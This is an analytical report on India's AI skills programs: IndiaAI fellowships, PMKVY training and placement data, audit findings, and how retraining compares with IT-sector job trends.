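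The skilling program in "over 100 colleges" that Vaishnaw mentioned in February could be a sign of progress, but it's hard to tell which program he meant because telecomlive doesn't name it. It can't be the working labs, since there were only about 30. He may have meant the 174 ITIs and polytechnics approved for a lab, which weren't yet teaching anything in one. More likely, he meant the institutions with fellows, which numbered 178 by July and could well have passed 100 by February. If so, calling it a program in "over 100 colleges" is generous, because the institutions averaged about four fellows each.

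Vaishnaw had made a much larger claim on 30 January, saying that more than 500,000 students had already acquired AI skills under the mission (Athrady, 2026, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). Even if the 27 labs had already trained all 10,800 people in their three-year plan, the labs and fellowships together would account for only about 2% of those students. He was probably counting people who had taken a short online course such as YUVA AI for ALL.

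### The case for a small program

A shortfall in fellowships matters less if India needs only a small number of AI researchers. The mission is supporting 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and 8 for smaller ones, including two models from the startup Sarvam AI and a speech model from Gnani.AI. Teams that build such models can be small. If each of the 20 proposals needed 25 people with doctorates, which would be a lot for a startup, they would need 500 in total, the same as the target for PhD fellows.

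These researchers are also hard to replace with a larger number of less trained people. Someone has to decide what data a Telugu speech model needs, notice when the training is going wrong and work out why. A mistake in this work can waste months of expensive computing. The mission has nearly four times as many GPUs as it originally planned, but fewer than half as many PhD fellows.

In practice the fellowship program already favors PhD students. They were to be under 4% of fellows but are about a third. Even if IndiaAI filled every place, about 60% of the money would go to the 500 PhD students, assuming each stayed for five years. The undergraduate grants are harder to justify on the same grounds. A student who receives 100,000 rupees for a final-year project has usually already chosen to study AI, having taken three courses in it, and the grant may not change what they do next.

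Critics can object that India will pay to train researchers who then leave, as some famous researchers have. Ashish Vaswani, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took his first degree in India, then earned his doctorate in California and made his career in the United States. The fellowship is a weak incentive to stay. At 90 rupees to the dollar, it pays roughly $780 to $890 a month, while American universities commonly pay doctoral students several times as much, and AI companies pay far more than that. IndiaAI's advertised conditions cover grades, courses and projects, but not where a fellow works afterwards.

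It's too early to know how many of these fellows will emigrate, because the first PhD fellows started in late 2024 at the earliest and few will finish before 2028. Some may find well-paid research jobs in India. According to PIB, foreign companies run more than 1,800 "global capability centres" there, which do technical and business work for the parent company, and over 500 of them focus on AI. A researcher who joins one stays in the country and pays tax there, but may contribute nothing to an Indian model. If half of the fellows emigrate, India will need to train twice as many to keep the same number, so emigration is more a reason to change the terms or add places than to give up on the program.

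The shortage of teachers is better documented. In guidelines for a course that retrains college lecturers, AICTE (2025) states that many institutions want to start programs in emerging fields but face an "acute shortage" of faculty with the expertise. The course teaches these fields to lecturers from disciplines such as mechanical, civil and electrical engineering. IndiaAI was also short of teachers for its labs, and asked companies to supply mentors to train the first batch under unpaid, non-binding agreements.

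This shortage limits everything else in the pillar. Without teachers, colleges can't offer the three AI courses an undergraduate needs for a fellowship, and 543 more labs will need at least 543 more instructors. A civil engineering lecturer can learn enough to teach a 90-hour introduction, but supervising a doctorate on speech recognition takes years of research experience. The best long-term solution is more people with AI doctorates who want to teach, so the PhD fellowships are the most valuable part of the program. However, the fellows would graduate too late to teach in the labs due to open now.

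It is less clear whether India has enough work for researchers. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports that AI's share of hiring has risen steadily, but it also points to gaps in research and describes the talent market as driven by business. NASSCOM, quoted by PIB, forecast that the number of AI professionals in India would roughly double, from 600,000–650,000 to 1.25 million by 2027. All 13,500 fellows would make up about 2% of that increase. Most of these AI jobs involve using AI in a business, such as connecting a bank's records to a chatbot, and don't require a doctorate.

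The government has not assessed the country's AI skills gap, as Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) reported in August, so it can't settle the matter. The numbers 8,000, 5,000 and 500 therefore don't rest on an official estimate of how many specialists employers or universities need. The risk of training too many PhD students seems small, because colleges are short of teachers and 20 teams are building models. For undergraduates, there is little evidence either way.

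### IndiaAI Mission 2.0

On 30 January 2026 Vaishnaw said the mission's first phase would end in five to six months and a second phase, IndiaAI Mission 2.0, would follow with significantly more money. On that schedule the first phase would end by about July, less than halfway through its five years and with about 5% of the fellowships awarded. Consultations on the second phase had not yet begun.

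Vaishnaw added at the summit in February that the new phase would put more weight on research and development and on spreading AI through the economy. Small firms would get ready-made AI tools on a shared platform modeled on UPI, India's instant payment system. The new phase would also provide more GPUs and Indian-designed chips, according to *IndiaAI Mission 2.0*, a summary by Vajiram & Ravi, which coaches candidates for the civil service exams.

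The plan includes little on talent beyond Vaishnaw's general remarks about upskilling. His most concrete promise, made in January, was AI facilities and curricula for 500 universities, though he doesn't seem to have tied it firmly to the second phase. Keeping that promise would do more for university courses than anything in the first phase, and it could help students at lesser-known colleges meet the three-course rule. More research spending would also create jobs for people with doctorates. But the outline has no new fellowship target and no plan for finding the teachers that 500 universities would need.

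The cabinet does not appear to have approved Mission 2.0 by early December 2026. On 15 July it approved the second phase of a separate semiconductor manufacturing program, with a budget of 1.27 trillion rupees (1.27 lakh crore), according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). An approval for AI would probably have attracted as much attention. Meanwhile, the first phase has continued past its supposed end. IndiaAI opened a new round of fellowships in October, with the same grants of 100,000 and 200,000 rupees as in 2024, and students have until 15 December to apply.

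## Job training under Skill India and its results

The skills ministry had trained 2.817 million people under PMKVY 4.0 by 30 June 2026. About 39,000 of them, or 1.4%, had trained for a job in AI, and the rest took courses in fields such as rubber, aviation and tourism. The AI courses rely on the same system of training centers, assessors and records as the other courses, so PMKVY's eleven-year history is a good guide to what an AI certificate may be worth to a job seeker.

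### From job role to certificate

Each PMKVY course prepares people for a "job role", an official job description with a list of standards. *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025), an audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), gives the example of a sales associate in a shop, for whom one standard is helping customers choose the right product. AI job roles include machine learning engineer, data scientist and data quality analyst. A person "enrolled in an AI job role" is taking a course and may never hold the job.

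Industry-led bodies called sector skill councils write the standards, and a national regulator approves them. Any company, charity or public institution can then register as a training provider and propose a training center. In the first three phases of PMKVY, the National Skill Development Corporation (NSDC), which is 49% state-owned, reviewed each application's documents and sent a third party to inspect the site. Ministry committees decided how many people each provider would train.

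Short-term training is for unemployed people and those who have dropped out of school or college. In the first three phases, it took 200 to 600 hours over no more than six months. The hours and entry requirements depended on the job role. A trainee steward in a restaurant, for instance, needed at least a year's work experience, while other roles required a certain level of schooling or a technical qualification.

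Trainees had to attend at least 70% of classes to take the assessment. The sector skill council appoints an outside agency to run it, so training centers don't grade their own students. Those who pass receive a certificate, and the training provider was supposed to help them find work.

PMKVY also certifies people who already know a trade, such as a mason who learned it on building sites. This route, Recognition of Prior Learning (RPL), involves at most 80 hours of orientation before the assessment and is not expected to lead to a new job. RPL produced almost half of the certificates in the first three phases, so the placement rate depends heavily on whether it includes them.

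More than 16,900 institutions, according to PIB, run PMKVY 4.0, including over 6,800 "skill hubs" that offer job training in schools and colleges. The scheme has added 189 job roles in what the ministry calls future skills. Its guidelines call for "future-ready" roles and mention AI and robotics, Business Standard reported in August.

### How many people finish an AI course

Jayant Chaudhary, India's skills minister, gave Parliament the figures for AI job roles on 10 August. The table compares them with the figures for all fields, which Business Standard's *Only 7% of candidates placed after PMKVY training, shows data* (2026) took from the scheme's public dashboard.

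| Stage | AI job roles (30 June 2026) | All fields (28 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 53,449 | 3.54 million |
| Trained | 39,104 | 2.85 million |
| Assessed | 28,345 | 2.04 million |
| Certified | 25,466 | 1.95 million |
| Certified as a share of enrolled | 48% | 55% |
| Certified as a share of assessed | 90% | 96% |

By the end of June, about 48% of the people who had enrolled in training for an AI job role had a certificate. Of the 28,345 who had taken the assessment, 90% passed. The other 25,104 hadn't taken it, and some of them may still have been on the course. Because the 48% is a share of everyone enrolled, new enrollments lower it even if no one fails.

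Probably few of the 27% of AI enrollees who don't count as trained were still studying. The dashboard shows 683,000 dropouts, nearly the whole gap between the 3.54 million people enrolled and the 2.85 million trained. In the IT sector, which presumably includes most AI job roles, 25.9% of enrollees dropped out, close to the 27% for AI.

The scheme has also slowed down. It had trained 2.709 million people by the end of 2025, according to *Viksit Bharat needs skilled India, not just certified India* (Tiwari, 2026), so it added only about 108,000 in the first half of 2026. In the two years to March, it averaged nearly 550,000 every six months. Unless the AI courses started much later than the others, most of the 14,345 people who had enrolled but not trained had probably left.

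Another 10,759 people had trained but not taken the assessment. Some may have been waiting for it. CAG examined eight states and found assessments held up to 1,270 days after a course ended. If all 10,759 eventually took the assessment and 90% passed, the share of AI enrollees with a certificate would rise from 48% to about 66%.

A single job role accounts for most of the difference in certification rates between AI and the rest of the scheme. AI Data Quality Analyst was the most popular, with 15,469 people enrolled, but only 32% of them had a certificate. That compares with 56% for data scientists, 62% for machine learning engineers and 72% for DevOps engineers, who keep software running and up to date. Without the data quality analysts, 54% of AI enrollees had a certificate, about the same as in the scheme as a whole. Many of the analysts may have dropped out or enrolled only recently.

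The job titles imply a high level of skill. The longest courses in the old range took 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time study. Someone with a computing degree could learn plenty of practical machine learning in that time. A school dropout, whom the scheme is also meant to help, could learn to check and clean data but would still be far from being what most employers mean by a machine learning engineer.

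### ITIs, rural colleges and Amazon

Students who want a longer vocational course can go to an ITI. The 13,888 institutes offer 169 courses, and enrollment rose from 1.251 million in the 2022–23 financial year to 1.47 million in 2025–26, according to PIB. The skills ministry classes 32 of its courses for ITIs as "new-age" or future skills courses, according to IANS's *Over 1.11 Crore Certified Under PMKVY, Minister Highlights* (2026). It has introduced only 14 ITI courses in the past three years, so at least 18 of the 32 must be older.

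Some states have moved faster. In Gujarat, more than 70 Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs) now teach 11 new courses, including AI, drones and electric vehicles, according to IANS's *Gujarat Skill Programmes Achieve 90% Placement Rate* (2026). PM-SETU, the national program to upgrade ITIs, may add others.

AI Careers for Women, the 320-hour program for rural colleges, is equivalent to about eight weeks of full-time study, which makes it more substantial than most AI courses. Twenty-five AI centers serve a network of "hub" and "spoke" colleges. About three-quarters of the roughly 10,000 students the program had reached by July were at spoke colleges. PIB says only that the program "reached" these students, so some may have done much less than 320 hours.

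The course adds to a degree its students are already working toward, which seems a sensible use of short training. A commerce student who can also analyze a company's sales data is more likely to be hired than someone who has only the AI certificate.

The newest scheme is with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. NSDC and a private company, Cultus Education, launched it on 23 August 2026 for young people in smaller cities, according to Business Standard's *Skill ministry, Amazon launch nationwide cloud, AI skilling programme* (2026). It aims to give 150,000 learners access to Amazon's online material on basic cloud computing and AI, and to have 10,000 of them go on to AWS re/Start, an intensive course with live instructors, practical exercises and mentors.

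The intensive course covers networking, security, programming, databases and the basics of AI, so it is also useful for ordinary IT jobs. Those who complete it get an AWS certification and "access to interview opportunities with local employers", but not a job placement. Only one learner in 15 will reach this stage.

All the teaching is online, so it can reach towns with no AI instructor, though employers there may have few cloud jobs. Amazon benefits from taking part because people who learn on its cloud, AWS, are more likely to recommend it at work. Many Indian companies use AWS, so the trainees may benefit as much as Amazon does.

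### Placements in the first three phases

On 27 July 2026 Chaudhary told Parliament that the first three phases of PMKVY (2015 to 2022) had certified 11.1 million people. Training providers had reported placing 2.438 million of them in jobs. Dividing one number by the other gives 22%, which is far too low.

The 11.1 million includes everyone certified through Recognition of Prior Learning (RPL), while the 2.438 million covers only short-term training. A mason who gets an RPL certificate for work he already does isn't looking for a placement, so he shouldn't be counted as a failure.

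It is fairer to leave out Recognition of Prior Learning (RPL) when comparing results. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) counted 5.614 million people certified through short-term training and special projects, which are courses for particular places or groups. Of these, 2.318 million (41%) had jobs, according to the scheme's records. Tiwari uses slightly different figures and gets about 43%.

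Even the 41% figure excludes people who dropped out or failed, because it is a share of those who earned a certificate. It also relies on reports from training providers, and providers in Kerala had submitted incorrect documents as proof of placements. The state government recovered 2.233 million rupees and blacklisted the agency after auditors discovered this, according to a press summary from CAG (2025).

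Placement rates varied widely between providers. Of the 586 that gave the most short-term training, 114 had placed fewer than 10% of their certificate holders. Together, these 114 had placed about 20,000 of the 588,000 people they certified. Leaving them out would raise the national rate from 41% to roughly 46%, so poor providers only partly explain the low rate. Some groups of trainees also had low placement rates. Of nearly 10,000 current and former members of the armed forces and their children who earned certificates through short-term training, 726 found jobs, mostly as beauty therapists' assistants and tailors.

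Reported placement rates are higher for some other schemes. Hindustan Times' *A third of skilling scheme trainees remain unplaced* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of trainees in a large rural program had found placements, a result that a panel still criticized. Gujarat's officials claim about 90% for government ITIs. IANS called this a "placement rate" in its headline, but the officials spoke of trainees "receiving placement support", which could mean only help with applications. One institute in Ahmedabad reported placing 1,238 of 1,436 trainees, or 86%. A high rate in Gujarat is believable because ITI courses are longer than PMKVY's and the state has many factories, but a short AI course might not do as well.

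### PMKVY 4.0 and the 7% figure

The current phase doesn't monitor placements because, according to Chaudhary, its focus has shifted to "empowering trainees to choose varied career paths". Trainees who open a repair shop or go back to college have used the training well, but a count of placements would leave them out. The ministry could also point to Kerala, where a requirement to prove placements led providers to submit bad paperwork. A provider with a placement target may push trainees into any job they can get.

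These reasons support counting other outcomes alongside placements better than they support dropping placements. A survey can record whether someone is employed, running a business or studying. PMKVY 4.0 already tracks certificate holders for a year to see whether they are working or in further education, Business Standard reports. If the ministry published the results by job role, it would answer most of the objection. Chaudhary's July statement to Parliament, as IANS reported it, included no results from the tracking.

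Without those results, journalists have used the dashboard. On 28 August it showed 200,224 placements among 2.85 million trained people, the source of Business Standard's 7%. The 2.85 million almost certainly covers PMKVY 4.0 alone. The newspaper writes that the placement data covers several phases of the scheme, but the first three phases alone trained more than 13.7 million people and placed over 2.3 million. The 200,224 placements are probably only those that were still recorded after the rules stopped requiring it.

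The true figure is therefore likely to be higher than 7%, but nobody can tell by how much. The rates for each sector are uncertain for the same reason. Among the largest sectors, telecom had the highest rate, at 17.5%, and management had the lowest, at 1.1%. Telecom firms may hire more trainees, or telecom training centers may keep better records, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Deepa, the software tester, would have a better chance of finding work if she trained as a network technician.

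### What the auditors found

Placement figures also depend on whether people with certificates actually did the training. CAG examined the records of the first three phases and, in 2022, sent auditors to 90 training centers in seven states. Four were closed. One of these, in Bihar, was supposed to be teaching four groups of trainees, and the state agency paid 572,000 rupees toward the courses even after the auditors pointed out that the center was closed.

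Only 13% of short-term training groups since 2018 complied with the rule on biometric attendance checks, according to PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary*. The worst problems were in a branch of Recognition of Prior Learning (RPL) that let large employers certify their own staff. The same photographs served as evidence for different courses, and one inspector had supposedly visited several states on the same day.

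The findings on entry requirements matter most for AI, since a machine learning course is hard to follow without some mathematics or programming. PMKVY had issued 123,533 certificates in job roles that required a technical qualification, and 85% of them went to trainees who didn't have one. Some of these trainees may have learned the work on the job, which RPL is meant to recognize, but this can't be confirmed because nobody filled in the system's field for work experience.

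The ministry promised better checks in PMKVY 4.0. It now verifies names and ages against Aadhaar, the national identity database, and in June 2025 it told CAG's auditors that its new online portal enforced the entry requirements. The auditors had examined PMKVY 4.0 data in October 2024 and found 4,361 certificates in technical job roles for people without the required qualification, and 40,897 for people without the required schooling. PMKVY 4.0 had also certified more than 100,000 trainees who were too young, as Chettri reported in *PMKVY* (2025).

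CAG did not examine how well PMKVY 4.0 works in practice, and the checks may have improved since 2024. The ministry issued new rules for assessments in February 2025. Inspections have led the government to register 41 police complaints over training centers, according to a Business Standard headline.

AI courses may also struggle to find good teachers, because people who can teach machine learning can earn far more working in the field. In a survey reported in the audit, 24% of 761 public schools and other institutions in the skill hub pilot said they had difficulty finding trainers because the pay was too low. The guidelines allowed 240,000 rupees a year, or 20,000 rupees a month, for a trainer with 120 students.

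### NITI Aayog's report on skilling

The most critical recent account is a government report, NITI Aayog's *Reimagining Skilling for Viksit Bharat@2047* (August 2026). It finds that results "remain uneven", although India has trained 76.7 million people since 2014–15. NITI Aayog worked with the consulting firm BCG and drew on two surveys, one of about 8,000 learners and one of about 4,000, as well as focus groups and more than 60 in-depth interviews. The report covers school pupils, students, workers, women, and young people who are neither working nor studying, groups totaling about 600 million people, but excludes farm workers.

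NITI Aayog groups the obstacles under information, access, money, teaching and government organization. Among workers who had not taken any training, 52% of those in formal jobs and 55% of those in informal jobs gave not knowing which courses exist as one of their top three reasons. Daily-wage workers lose income when they attend class, so they may be unable to afford even a free course.

For women, distance is a large part of the problem. NITI Aayog writes that about 75% of women prefer courses within 5 kilometers of home, but the 1,938 women surveyed were actually asked how far they had traveled for a course. Their answers show what they managed to do, which may be less than they wanted, and leave out women who never enrolled because the nearest center was too far away. Either way, the result favors programs that teach women at the college they already attend, such as AI Careers for Women.

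The complaints about teaching apply to AI courses. In the survey, 80% of higher-education students named a lack of practical experience and contact with industry as a major problem. NITI Aayog also finds that mid-career workers and people in disappearing jobs have no organized way to retrain before AI affects them. PMKVY was not designed for such retraining, since its short-term courses are meant for people without jobs, and RPL would only certify Deepa in the testing she already knows how to do.

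NITI Aayog blames much of this on how the government pays for training. Most funding depends on how many people enroll, so providers have little reason to care what happens to trainees afterward. NITI Aayog wants payments to depend on verified jobs, higher wages or how long people stay employed. Options include vouchers that learners can spend where they choose, and loans they repay once they have work. Pravesh Dudani, the founder of a skills university, made the same point in NDTV's *Despite Training 7.67 Crore Individuals, Outcomes Remain Uneven*, asking "what changed for the learner?"

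Paying providers for results might lead them to turn away the people who are hardest to place, such as school dropouts and mothers who can work only part-time. Some might also submit false documents to get paid for placements, as happened in Kerala. The change would need independent checks, which PMKVY has often lacked.

The report covers learners' experiences better than the results of training, and parts of it need to be read with care. According to its disclaimer, NITI Aayog doesn't confirm the authenticity of the data or the accuracy of the methods. The report also attributes an identical sentence to both a recent ITI graduate in rural Maharashtra and a data analyst in New Delhi. The surveys are probably more reliable than the quotations.

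Its main evidence on pay comes from BCG's 2023 survey. Graduates with a general degree in arts, science or commerce started on an average of 29,000 rupees a month if they had extra skills training and 22,000 rupees if they didn't. Pay in both groups grew by 3.2% a year. At that rate, the gap of 7,000 rupees a month, or 84,000 rupees in the first year, adds up to NITI Aayog's figure of about 970,000 rupees over ten years.

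That would be an excellent return on a short course if the course caused it. But graduates who pay for extra training may also be more ambitious, live in bigger cities or have richer parents, and any of these could raise their pay. Placement rates don't isolate the effect of training either. If 41 out of 100 trainees find jobs and 35 of them would have found one anyway, the training helped six people find work.

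The placement figures for PMKVY can't show how many jobs the training produced, because they don't compare trainees with similar people who didn't get a place. When a course has more qualified applicants than seats, the center can make this comparison by drawing lots for the seats and following both groups for a year or two. The AI job roles would suit such a trial because they are new and fairly small.

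Employers seem to value PMKVY. According to Tiwari, an earlier NITI Aayog evaluation found that 94% of the employers surveyed would hire more people trained under the scheme, though a survey answer doesn't commit them to hiring anyone. It is also hard to know whether employers of tailors and electricians would say the same about AI data quality analysts.

### Training for AI without an estimate of demand

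Chaudhary told Parliament on 10 August that the government had made no specific estimate of how many people with AI skills employers need or how many they lack, Business Standard reported. Two weeks earlier, he had said that the government carries out skill gap studies "from time to time" and uses them to guide its training. Sector skill councils have done these studies for electronics, logistics and advanced manufacturing, among other fields. So the ministry has a method for estimating skill gaps but has not applied it to AI, which it lists first among its future skills.

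The gap matters because CAG and PRS trace PMKVY's low placement rate mainly to job roles chosen without checking what employers wanted. The AI courses could easily repeat this mistake. The course for the most popular AI job role trains people to check data, and AI models are taking over some of the simpler checks. Demand for people who do this work might still grow, since companies need clean data to use AI, but the 15,469 people who enrolled have no official estimate of that demand.

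An assessment would help only if the ministry acted on it, and the ministry has a poor record of doing so. A 2015 national policy estimated how many new workers each sector would need by 2022. Construction accounted for 28% of that need but only 3% of PMKVY's certificates for new training, while electronics accounted for 4% of the need and 17% of the certificates. The ministry replied that more than 20 other ministries also train people and that no single scheme has to match the national pattern. That is reasonable in principle, but the ministry couldn't give the auditors any data on what the other ministries had taught.

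Forecasts also go out of date. The 2015 policy relied on studies from 2010 to 2014 to plan training until 2022. AI is changing far faster than construction did in those years, so a detailed estimate of how many data scientists India will need in 2030 could be wrong within a year of publication.

Recent trainees' employment results would be a more practical guide. If most of last year's DevOps engineers were working in the field and most of the data quality analysts were not, the ministry would know where to add places and applicants would know which course to choose. PMKVY 4.0 tracks trainees for one year, which should already provide much of this information.

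## Retraining people already in work

PMKVY's short courses are for people without jobs, but Deepa, the software tester, already has one. The AP article linked reskilling to the threat to jobs like hers. In Indian IT, that threat has so far mostly meant slow hiring, plus one very large round of job cuts. Deepa can retrain through her employer, FutureSkills Prime or a private course, but there is little evidence that any of them would keep her in work.

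### Jobs in IT services

India's technology industry had about 5.95 million employees in the year to March 2026, up from 5.82 million a year earlier, according to Dataquest's *Nasscom outlook*. That is a rise of 2.3%, while revenue rose by 6.1% to $315 billion, according to Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). The industry added 135,000 people, but would have added about 355,000 if staff numbers had grown as fast as revenue.

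AI probably explains part of this gap, but higher prices and a shift to better-paid work would also raise revenue per employee. The gap was about as wide the year before, when revenue grew by 5.9% and the industry added 133,000 people, according to Business Standard's *IT services to cross $300 bn milestone in revenue for FY26*. NASSCOM's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed that companies were hiring fewer people from college campuses.

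The five largest IT services companies, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, have done worse than the industry as a whole.

| Employer | Period | Net change in staff |
|---|---|---|
| Whole technology industry | Year to March 2026 | Up 135,000 |
| Five largest IT services companies | Year to March 2026 | Down more than 7,000 |
| TCS alone | Year to March 2026 | Down more than 23,000 |
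| Five largest IT services companies | April to September 2026 | Up 16,055 |

TCS was the main reason for the fall, according to IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*. The other four companies together gained about 16,000 employees.

In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 2% of its global workforce, or just over 12,000 people, mainly in middle and senior positions (The Quint, 2025). Its headcount then fell by 19,755 in three months. The company said this figure combined resignations and dismissals (Rediff, *TCS Headcount Drops*) and indicated that only about 6,000 of the exits were involuntary (Telangana Today). The union NITES alleges that TCS forced people to resign, arguing that voluntary departures can't explain the drop because the company's attrition rate was falling at the time (Outlook Business, *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union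 Alleges Forced Resignations*, 2025).

TCS's account is at least possible. Its attrition rate was 13.3% in the year to September 2026 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). At that rate about 80,000 people leave each year, so TCS could shrink by 20,000 in a quarter just by not hiring. But this doesn't rule out forced resignations, because the company may record an employee who resigns under pressure like any other leaver.

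None of these figures shows how many jobs AI has eliminated. TCS blamed a realignment of its workforce and slower demand. People Matters' *TCS to Wipro* attributes the 2025 hiring stall at the five companies to a combination of cautious clients, lower technology spending and AI. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, says the rising cost of AI and data centers is one reason for weak hiring, according to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu's IT Hiring Concerns*. If he is right, some of the investment the government welcomes is being funded with money that used to pay for new staff.

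Hiring picked up in 2026, mostly at TCS, which added about 13,500 of the 16,055 people the five companies gained between April and September. TCS still employs about 15,000 fewer people than in June 2025. HCLTech reached a record 230,339 employees, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh* (2026). Infosys had only 551 more employees than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

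Recruitment firms are gloomier. In August HAN Digital's *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026) forecast that IT and outsourcing companies would add fewer than 70,000 people between April and September, down from about 95,000 in the same months of 2025. Another firm, Xpheno, found that headcount at major IT companies had fallen 3% in 2026, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the companies' own figures, unless Xpheno counts different companies or only some of their staff.

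Companies are also changing the kind of people they hire, which the totals don't show. Neeti Sharma, head of the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, says layoffs now exceed replacement hiring among people with five to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and basic technical support. So Deepa's profession is shrinking even though her industry is not. Sharma blames AI for reducing the routine work in these roles. She told Business Standard (*IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026) that hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialized engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall is down 3%.

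### Call centers

The data on call centers are much worse. NASSCOM's annual review puts the revenue of business process management, which includes call centers, at $59 billion, but doesn't give the number of workers. The best official estimate, from NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), is that there were 2 to 2.5 million customer service workers in 2023. The roadmap projects that by 2031 the number could fall to 1.8 million or rise to 3.1 million.

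The range is wide because AI can both remove call center work from India and bring more of it there. A chatbot can tell a customer where her parcel is, which used to be a junior agent's job. But software that translates speech or softens an accent also lets an agent in India take calls that a company once kept in Ohio or Poland. NITI Aayog reports that large international call center companies are adding jobs in India for this reason. The head of one of them, Teleperformance India, sat on the roadmap's expert council, so the report may reflect the industry's own view. Chatbots that speak well enough could also take over the relocated calls before long.

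### Retraining inside the companies

Companies do most of the retraining of IT workers themselves. According to NASSCOM, the industry has "upskilled" more than 2 million professionals in AI, including 200,000 to 300,000 in advanced skills. The full group is about a third of the workforce, and those trained in advanced skills are 3% to 5%.

Nasscom doesn't define either term. An employee who watched a two-hour video on writing prompts and one who spent four months learning to build AI systems could both be among the 2 million. Nasscom also doesn't report how many changed roles afterwards, so the figure doesn't measure reskilling in the strict sense. Most of the 2 million are probably doing the same job with new tools. The training may still help them, because a tester who works faster with AI is more likely to keep their job during layoffs than one who refuses to use it.

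The trade association seems to think courses are not enough. In its foreword to KPMG's *Reorganise or fall behind* (2026), it calls AI "a fundamental workforce reset" and wants companies to redesign career paths as well as teach AI skills.

Recent hiring suggests that companies often find it easier to train a graduate than to retrain an experienced employee. TCS cut middle and senior staff in 2025 and expects to hire 25,000 graduates this financial year. Infosys is aiming for 20,000. HCLTech hired 6,136 new graduates in a quarter when its total headcount rose by 6,450. A graduate earns much less than Deepa and has no old habits to unlearn, but knows nothing about the clients.

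TCS has taken on more subcontractors, partly to get skills it needs quickly, according to its chief financial officer. Tougher American visa rules have also raised the industry's subcontracting costs. Even so, TCS could not supply all the skills it wanted from its own staff, despite having one of the country's largest training operations.

### FutureSkills Prime

The main public option for someone like Deepa is FutureSkills Prime, an online platform covering ten fields, including AI, cybersecurity, cloud computing and big data. The government advertises more than 2,800 "courses and pathways", but most are short. In December 2025 the catalog had just over 500 courses and more than 2,000 "digital fluency pathways", according to Lokmat Times' *FutureSkills PRIME benefits over 15.78 lakh candidates in IT sector* (2025).

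Many FutureSkills Prime courses are free. For paid ones, the government refunds half the fee, up to 8,000 rupees for an advanced ("deep skilling") course and 3,000 rupees for a foundation or bridge course, according to Dataquest's *Nasscom and MeitY launch FutureSkills Prime incentive program for online courses*. Each learner can get back at most 14,500 rupees in total, according to MeitY's *FutureSkills Prime Incentive Program*. Employees of any company qualify, as do government staff, interns and apprentices.

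A learner who takes an advanced course costing 20,000 rupees gets 8,000 rupees back after passing the assessment and applying within 60 days. Anyone who fails gets nothing. The refund gives learners a reason to finish, but they have to pay the full fee up front. The free advanced courses carry a smaller reward of 1,000 rupees, plus 600 for the assessment. To get it, learners must enroll in a paid course within 180 days, according to Oneindia, so the scheme also steers people toward paid courses.

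Completions have grown quickly. The table compares figures from the Directorate General of Employment (2025) with those the government gave Parliament in the summer of 2026, as reported in Kashmir Life's *786 Jammu Kashmir Candidates Trained in AI, 416 Certified Under FutureSkills PRIME*.

| Stage | May 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1.999 million | Over 3.4 million |
| Enrolled in a course | 865,000 | Over 2.3 million |
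| Completed or certified | 410,000 | Over 1.3 million |

About 57% of the people who enrolled have finished, which is good for an online platform, though many of the courses are short. About a third of those who registered never started a course. In an earlier count, 320,000 of 865,000 enrollments were in AI or big data, according to Free Press Journal's *AI to create new job opportunities*.

The government doesn't publish the share of the platform's users who have jobs, but many appear to be students. About 86% come from smaller cities, while IT jobs are concentrated in a few large ones. Tamil Nadu, which has many engineering colleges, had 161,190 people enrolled in AI and big data courses over three years. Karnataka, whose capital Bengaluru is the center of the IT industry, came fourth among the states with 46,534. If the platform mainly served IT workers, Karnataka would probably be much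 closer to Tamil Nadu. The program is also building its courses into college curricula, which would add students.

So FutureSkills Prime probably does more to prepare young people for their first job than to retrain people already in work. That is useful, but it means few of the 1.3 million completions can count as protection for workers like Deepa.

### Civil servants and private courses

Government employees have their own training platform, iGOT Karmayogi. It had more than 17 million users and 218 courses on AI and other new technologies in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026). More than 6.1 million officials, or about 36% of users, have completed at least one AI course, Kashmir Life reports.

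This is the only program here that clearly reaches large numbers of people in work. But it upskills officials for the jobs they already have, and few permanent officials are likely to lose those jobs to AI soon. The benefit should come from better work, such as a pension office clearing its backlog because its clerks can summarize long files, and course completions don't measure that. The government's 4.5-hour introduction, YUVA AI for ALL, is also on iGOT, so some of the 6.1 million may have taken only that course.

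Private companies also sell AI courses, and demand is booming among professionals and job seekers (Bundhun, 2026, *India's push to upskill workers for an AI-powered future*). Workers who fear for their jobs are easy to sell to, and they usually can't tell whether a course will help until they have paid for it. Before paying, they could ask the school how many of last year's students changed jobs and whether they can speak to some of those students.

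### Would retraining protect Deepa?

Reskilling protects workers against job loss only if someone can tell which jobs are at risk, there are enough new jobs, a course can get a worker from the old job to the new one, and the new skills stay useful as AI improves. If any of these conditions isn't met, a worker could pass every assessment and still be out of work.

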